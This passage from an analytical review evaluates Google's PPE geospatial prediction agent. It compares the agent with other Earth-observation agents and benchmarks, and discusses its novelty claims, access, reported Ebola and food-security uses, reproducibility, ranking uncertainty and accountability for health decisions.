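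Some of these gaps would be smaller in practice. The LLM alone could only score zero on GeoExpertQueries, because the grading rules give no credit for answers from memory. The GeoKTools questions were written around operations that the agent's tools support. The Python environment in the second set-up couldn't download anything. A coding agent with internet access could fetch satellite images itself and might close much of the gap, but Slonim and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

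The scores on GeoExpertQueries also measure whether the agent took sensible steps, not whether its conclusions were right. An AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the responses. Three experts rated 69 responses to check the grader, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their average rating, about as high as could be expected given how often the experts disagreed. CBGB is better evidence that the agent gets correct answers, because other researchers wrote the questions and each question has a numerical answer to check against.

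Even fixed answers can go out of date. Slonim and colleagues had to correct four of CBGB's answers because the European satellite images had been reprocessed and a protected area had new boundaries. PPE's tests have the same weakness, since agencies also revise their figures.

### How other agents do on satellite data

The UnivEARTH benchmark shows how quickly results in this field become outdated. In *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation*, published in July 2026, Kao, Zhao and colleagues asked agents 408 yes/no questions based on NASA Earth Observatory articles, which the agents had to answer by writing programs for Google Earth Engine. The agents got 40.0% right, worse than guessing, and over 44% of the programs failed to run. When allowed to reflect on their errors and try again, agents using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 reached about 60%.

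Three months later, every set-up in the October evaluation scored at least 87% on the 140-question version, compared with about 33% for the best systems of early 2025. But Slonim and colleagues didn't require a program, as the earlier evaluation had, and the LLM alone could answer most questions from memory because NASA's articles state the findings. The high scores therefore don't show that the models can analyse satellite images. The CBGB results do suggest that agents with suitable tools have largely overcome the earlier problem of programs that wouldn't run.

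Other research groups have built agents with their own tools. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an LLM 104 tools for tasks such as calculating drought indices, detecting objects and fitting trends. Its benchmark has 248 questions written or checked by experts and uses 13,729 images. One question is how fast the volume of residential buildings in Shanghai grew between 1980 and 2025. The agent has to subtract non-residential from total volume for each year, average the results over the city, and fit a line. The benchmark scores both the final answer and the choice and order of tools. Feng and colleagues report that Earth-Agent did substantially better than two general-purpose agents from 2025, Manus and OpenAI's Operator.

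In *OpenEarthAgent* (February 2026), Shabbir, Sheikh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, for this work instead of relying on instructions. They used 14,538 worked examples that show which tool to call at each step. On 1,169 test tasks, which include measuring distances and detecting burned land, the trained model consistently beat a strong baseline and was competitive with recent open and closed models. PPE uses off-the-shelf LLMs, so this kind of training might make a smaller and cheaper version possible.

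Both papers came out well before the October evaluation, so they aren't a good guide to what general-purpose agents can do now. They also test whether an agent can extract an answer that is already in the images or maps, whereas PPE's tests require the system to estimate a value that its inputs are not supposed to contain.

Agents designed for Earth observation can beat general ones on specialised tasks, according to ESA Φ-lab's *Five takeaways from the Agentic AI for Earth Observation workshop*. It summarises an October 2026 meeting in Berlin, organised by the European Space Agency's innovation laboratory and a Berlin research institute. It also concludes that more agents and more tool calls don't necessarily improve the results, so the 793 steps in PPE's Ebola run are not in themselves a sign of quality. The workshop's organisers also want records that cover the whole workflow, from the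 original data to the result. PPE's audit of its data sources would be only part of such a record.

More competitors are likely. In December, NVIDIA released GeoNeMo, an open toolkit with skills, processing libraries and software for adapting geospatial models. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) gives no test results. Developers would still have to build a system that turns a request into a prediction, as PPE does.

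### Is PPE the first of its kind?

Ma and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, PPE is the first system to "autonomously select, align, and fuse heterogeneous embedding sources" in an agent that also builds the model. The claim is narrow, because earlier work had done parts of this. Bell and colleagues combined PDFM and AlphaEarth by hand in October 2025, and their agent could train a model on PDFM embeddings. In April 2026, *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* studied how an agent could reason with AlphaEarth embeddings, but used only that source.

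PPE's remaining claim to novelty is that it chooses among several sources and combines them without help. The claim may well be true, since none of the systems described above clearly did this earlier. But the PPE paper's review of earlier work isn't a thorough search for predecessors, because it doesn't mention Earth-Agent, OpenEarthAgent or the April study.

Being first also matters less if choosing between sources doesn't improve the predictions. PPE could use either of two Google sources, PDFM and AlphaEarth, or both. The disaster test is the clearest trial of this ability, because PPE could choose separately for each target. Yet on the targets for which it used only embeddings, it did no better than the October 2025 model, which always used both sources.

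### The missing rival

Ma and colleagues compared PPE with reduced versions of itself, simple models and earlier published results. They did not run other agents on PPE's tasks, nor did they run AutoML software, ERA or AlphaEvolve. Pasumarthi and Shetty say that existing AutoML and LLM agents can't handle geospatial workflows on their own, but neither the blog post nor the paper includes a test of this claim.

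The most informative rival would be a strong general coding agent, one that can write and run programs and search the web. It could take the health test three times, with the same training and test tracts as PPE:

1. With PPE's finished table. If it also scored about 77%, PPE's model-building stage would have no advantage over a general agent's.
2. With the embeddings, access to Data Commons and the web, and PPE's short prompt. A score of 77% would mean that the embeddings and public data were enough, without PPE's procedure for choosing covariates. A score of 70% would suggest that the procedure was worth about seven points.
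3. With the same access and the four rules of the Feature Gate. If the score fell well below that of the second run, the agent had probably been using columns that leaked the answer.

The second and third runs would need another safeguard, to stop the agent from downloading the answers. The CDC's estimates for the test tracts are online, and Data Commons carries CDC health data. PPE could also download the answers when it searches for data, although its score of 76.8% suggests that it didn't. Blocking the known sources would help, but there could be copies anywhere on the web.

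Testing systems on events that haven't happened yet would prevent them from looking up the answers. For example, a live test of weekly Ebola forecasts could compare PPE with a coding agent that has the same LLM and data. This would show whether PPE's specialised design does better than a general agent.

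## Who can use it, and what has it been used for?

Google announced PPE without offering outsiders a way to use it. It has since widened experimental access to its Geospatial Reasoning agent, which can call PPE, so some people may be able to use PPE that way. The only reported direct user of PPE is Congo's epidemic modelling unit, which has close ties to the team behind the paper. The report of that work contains no mention of any change in where help went.

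### How to get access

On its Earth AI page, Google has advertised a "new experimental research capability" that would combine a user's own data with Earth AI embeddings and datasets, and train predictive models from "simple prompts". The description matches what PPE does, although Google doesn't name PPE there. Google also invited people to sign up for a preview of Earth AI's "deep analysis capabilities" and for broader access to its models and data.

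In October 2025, Google offered access to selected groups. It opened its imagery, population and environment models to "Trusted Testers" on Google Cloud and promised US professional users of Google Earth a tool for searching satellite images (*New updates and more access to Google Earth AI*). Social and humanitarian organisations could also apply for access, according to The Decoder's *Google integrates Earth AI and Gemini language models*.

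Google Research published two more posts in October 2026, one on Earth AI's foundation models for public health (6 October) and one on its geospatial agents (14 October). With the later post, Google extended experimental access to its Geospatial Reasoning agent in two ways, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 地理空間 AI 工具升級* (Yeh 葉安庭, 2026). One is Ask Google Earth, a chat window inside Google Earth. The other is an agent-to-agent (A2A) interface that lets an organisation's own AI agent send Google's agent a task and get the result back. For example, a health ministry's agent could ask which of the ministry's clinics lie in a flood zone.

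Users of the agent's interface can also upload their own tables and map files. PPE would need these uploads because it learns from known values that the user supplies.

It isn't clear whether everyone with access to the agent can run PPE. Yeh reports that the agent can train custom predictive models, and Slonim and colleagues list PPE among its tools. But in August, the examples in Google's *Get started with Ask Google Earth* were much simpler, such as finding the Boston zip codes with more than five coffee shops. Users needed only a Google Account and a web browser. Google warned them that the system might interpret words like "near" and "large" arbitrarily. If a user asked for the districts "most at risk", the software would similarly have to decide what that meant.

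Google classes Ask Google Earth as an experimental feature, so it may change after an aid agency has come to rely on it. Crowe (2026), in *A Google Maps Roundup*, calls the October tools "pro-level stuff", whereas Ma and colleagues aim to let non-experts build models instantly.

### Who has used it

Yeh lists several uses of Earth AI from Google's October post. Only the first involves PPE.

| Organisation | System | Reported use |
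|---|---|---|
| Epidemic Modeling and Intelligence Unit (UMIE), Congo | PPE | Estimated the risk of Ebola transmission |
| WHO's regional office for Africa | Geospatial Reasoning agent | Found 48 exposed communities, with more than 45,500 people at risk, along remote mining corridors in Congo |
| People in Need, an aid organisation | Geospatial Reasoning agent | Analysed 14 past cyclone tracks to find high-risk villages |
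| GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty | Geospatial Reasoning agent | Counted the people exposed to Cyclone Maila's winds, and assessed tornado losses in Mississippi |

UMIE is hardly an independent user of PPE. Ma and colleagues used a public register of Ebola cases from a GitHub account named INRB-UMIE, and two INRB researchers are co-authors of their paper. Yeh gives no dates for UMIE's work, so it could be the test described in the paper, in which PPE's lists included 15 of 18 newly infected zones, or a later use during the outbreak.

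In the sentence about UMIE, Yeh also cites maps with up to eight times the resolution and a 12% improvement over traditional demographic data in predicting health outcomes. Neither figure matches PPE's Ebola results. Both more likely come from research on Google's embeddings, the subject of the 6 October post, so crediting them to PPE would require better evidence.

WHO Africa's result comes from separate work with a different system. That work found communities along a corridor and added up their populations, which mostly involves combining existing maps. The result doesn't show that PPE can predict where Ebola will spread next, and the 45,500 people were at risk, not infected.

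These reports document faster analysis. People in Need did in minutes what had previously taken days of manual mapping. Elsewhere in the Ebola response, AI cut the work on a situation report from a day to an hour, according to Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026). But Yeh doesn't report that UMIE or WHO Africa sent a team or a laboratory somewhere different because of PPE's output. To show that, UMIE could publish a dated record of the zones PPE ranked highest one Monday, the teams that went there as a result, and what they found. It would also need to know where the teams would have gone otherwise.

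Google's partners had used the same embeddings in health projects before PPE existed. *How Google Earth AI's planetary intelligence is supporting global public health* (Matias and Howell, 2026) describes several. In Malawi, Cooper/Smith, which receives funding from Google's charitable arm, combined PDFM and AlphaEarth with local data to predict how many people would use each clinic. Researchers at Mount Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital estimated measles vaccination rates for US ZIP codes, a downscaling task. Google and WHO's regional office for Africa tested a cholera model that improved forecasting accuracy by more than 35% over standard models.

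PPE could shorten projects like these, but good forecasts don't necessarily change decisions. Matias and Howell mostly describe what the predictions "can" or "could" help officials do, rather than what officials have done with them.

### What an outsider would need to repeat the tests

An outsider can't currently rerun PPE as Ma and colleagues ran it. The table shows what is available.

| What is needed | Available? |
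|---|---|
| PPE's code | No. The paper announces no release |
| The LLMs | Unknown. Ma and colleagues call them "frontier" and "off-the-shelf" but don't name them |
| The finished tables of selected data | No. The paper names many sources but doesn't include the tables or PPE's audits of them |
| PDFM embeddings | Restricted. Listed as "Pre-General Availability + Research Use" |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | Yes |
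| US health, disaster and vulnerability figures | Yes |
| Congolese case data | Yes, on GitHub, with the other non-confidential Ebola data |
| Nigerian household data | Not with the paper. WFP supplied anonymised records to the team |
| Example prompts | Yes, though some contain errors |

The missing LLM names matter because the LLM, though it doesn't make the predictions, chooses the covariates and applies the Feature Gate. A different LLM could therefore produce a different table. Companies also withdraw old models, so even Google may eventually be unable to repeat the original runs.

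Much of the evidence could still be checked without PPE. The most useful number missing from the health test is the score for covariates without embeddings. Anyone can calculate a good approximation by training ordinary boosted trees on the CDC's estimates and the Data Commons statistics, which are both public.

The Nigerian result is also closer to being reproducible than the table suggests. PPE's final model there used only the date, night lights and vegetation, so rebuilding it wouldn't require PDFM. The obstacle is the survey data, but WFP could publish the monthly state averages without releasing any household's answers, and Ma and colleagues could add their local estimates.

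For Ebola, the 50 zone names in PPE's five forecasts would be the smallest release and the most valuable. With those names, the 18 zones that became infected, and the baseline's lists for the same dates, anyone could recount the scores in a few minutes and see whether PPE found the zones that were hard to predict or only the obvious ones.

### Google's case for wider access

Pasumarthi and Shetty argue that PPE lets researchers, aid organisations and policymakers build models without specialist engineers, and so respond faster in a crisis. In the Ebola outbreak, for example, a team that began work when the government declared the outbreak in mid-May and took four weeks to build a model would have finished around 12 June, when Congo had nearly 800 confirmed cases.

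Monica Bharel, a PPE co-author, argues in World Health Summit's *Actionable Intelligence* that health agencies often keep case data apart from data on the weather, floods and movements of people that help spread disease. A tool that combines them would be most useful to a health department with no one to do it by hand.

But building a model faster doesn't let it forecast further ahead. PPE's Ebola forecasts cover one week. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, emphasise the time between a warning and the event, and report that Google's three-day cyclone forecasts are now as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. They also acknowledge that prediction alone can't prevent people from being displaced. Acting on a forecast still takes staff, vehicles and money.

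### Who checks the model?

According to Yeh, the Geospatial Reasoning agent shows its plan and data sources with every answer so that experts can review them. This is a sensible safeguard, but PPE's intended users include organisations without such experts. Their staff might not know that two of the listed sources come from the same survey.

A non-specialist can test PPE's predictions by withholding some known values. A health department with its own figures for 100 districts, for example, could give PPE 80 of them and compare its predictions for the other 20 with the real values. PPE can't have looked up the withheld figures if they have never been online. The test would still miss leakage from a column that exists for all 100 districts but not for the places where the department needs predictions.

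The UN humanitarian office's Centre for Humanitarian Data has published a peer-review framework under which outside experts assess a predictive model before agencies rely on it. But if PPE builds a model in an hour and the review takes two weeks, the review uses up most of the time saved. Agencies could have the data sources, prediction target and test reviewed before a crisis, then rerun the approved set-up with new figures when one begins.

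They can also limit which decisions depend on the forecast. Etien Luc Koua of WHO Africa says that forecasting models help to verify rumours of illness and clusters of unexplained deaths (ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026)). Congo already has a mobile-phone system that collects and sorts such alerts. If PPE's ranking only set the order in which alerts were investigated, a mistake would delay an investigation, not cancel it.

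### Showing how uncertain a ranking is

Ma and colleagues give no range for any single district, so a ranked list can make small differences look meaningful.

Suppose PPE predicts that 42% of households in one Nigerian local government area have too little to eat, and 40% in another. Its predictions for such areas were off by an average of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 45% chance that the second area is really the hungrier one. With predictions of 60% and 40%, the chance falls to about 13%. An agency could reasonably act on the 20-point difference, but the 2-point difference is weak evidence of which area is hungrier.

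A better report would give each place a range and group places that can't be reliably told apart. For Ebola, it would give each zone's probability of infection, because a list of ten doesn't show whether the eleventh zone was almost as likely as the tenth.

### Who answers for a wrongly ranked district?

Ma and colleagues don't discuss who would be responsible if a health ministry relied on PPE and missed an outbreak. For example, the ministry might send its testing teams to PPE's top ten zones while Ebola spreads unnoticed in the zone ranked 14th. The cause might be an outdated file from a statistics office, a column that the Feature Gate should have rejected, or a badly worded prompt.

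In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), WHO calls for properly trained people to use AI under appropriate conditions, and for ways to challenge decisions based on algorithms and obtain redress. By that standard, the ministry is responsible for choosing where the teams went and can't pass that responsibility to the software. Google should answer for faults that the ministry couldn't have found, such as an error in how PPE processes the data.

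To sort this out afterwards, the ministry would need to keep the prompt, the finished table, the audit of sources, the full ranking and the name of the person who approved the decision. To challenge the ranking, people in the 14th zone would also need to know that it had influenced where the teams went.

If teams test only in the top ten zones, they will find cases mainly there and may never discover some of the forecast's mistakes. The forecast will look accurate, and the next model, trained on those cases, will rate similar zones as the dangerous ones. Sending a few teams to randomly chosen lower-ranked zones would help reveal what the ranking had missed.
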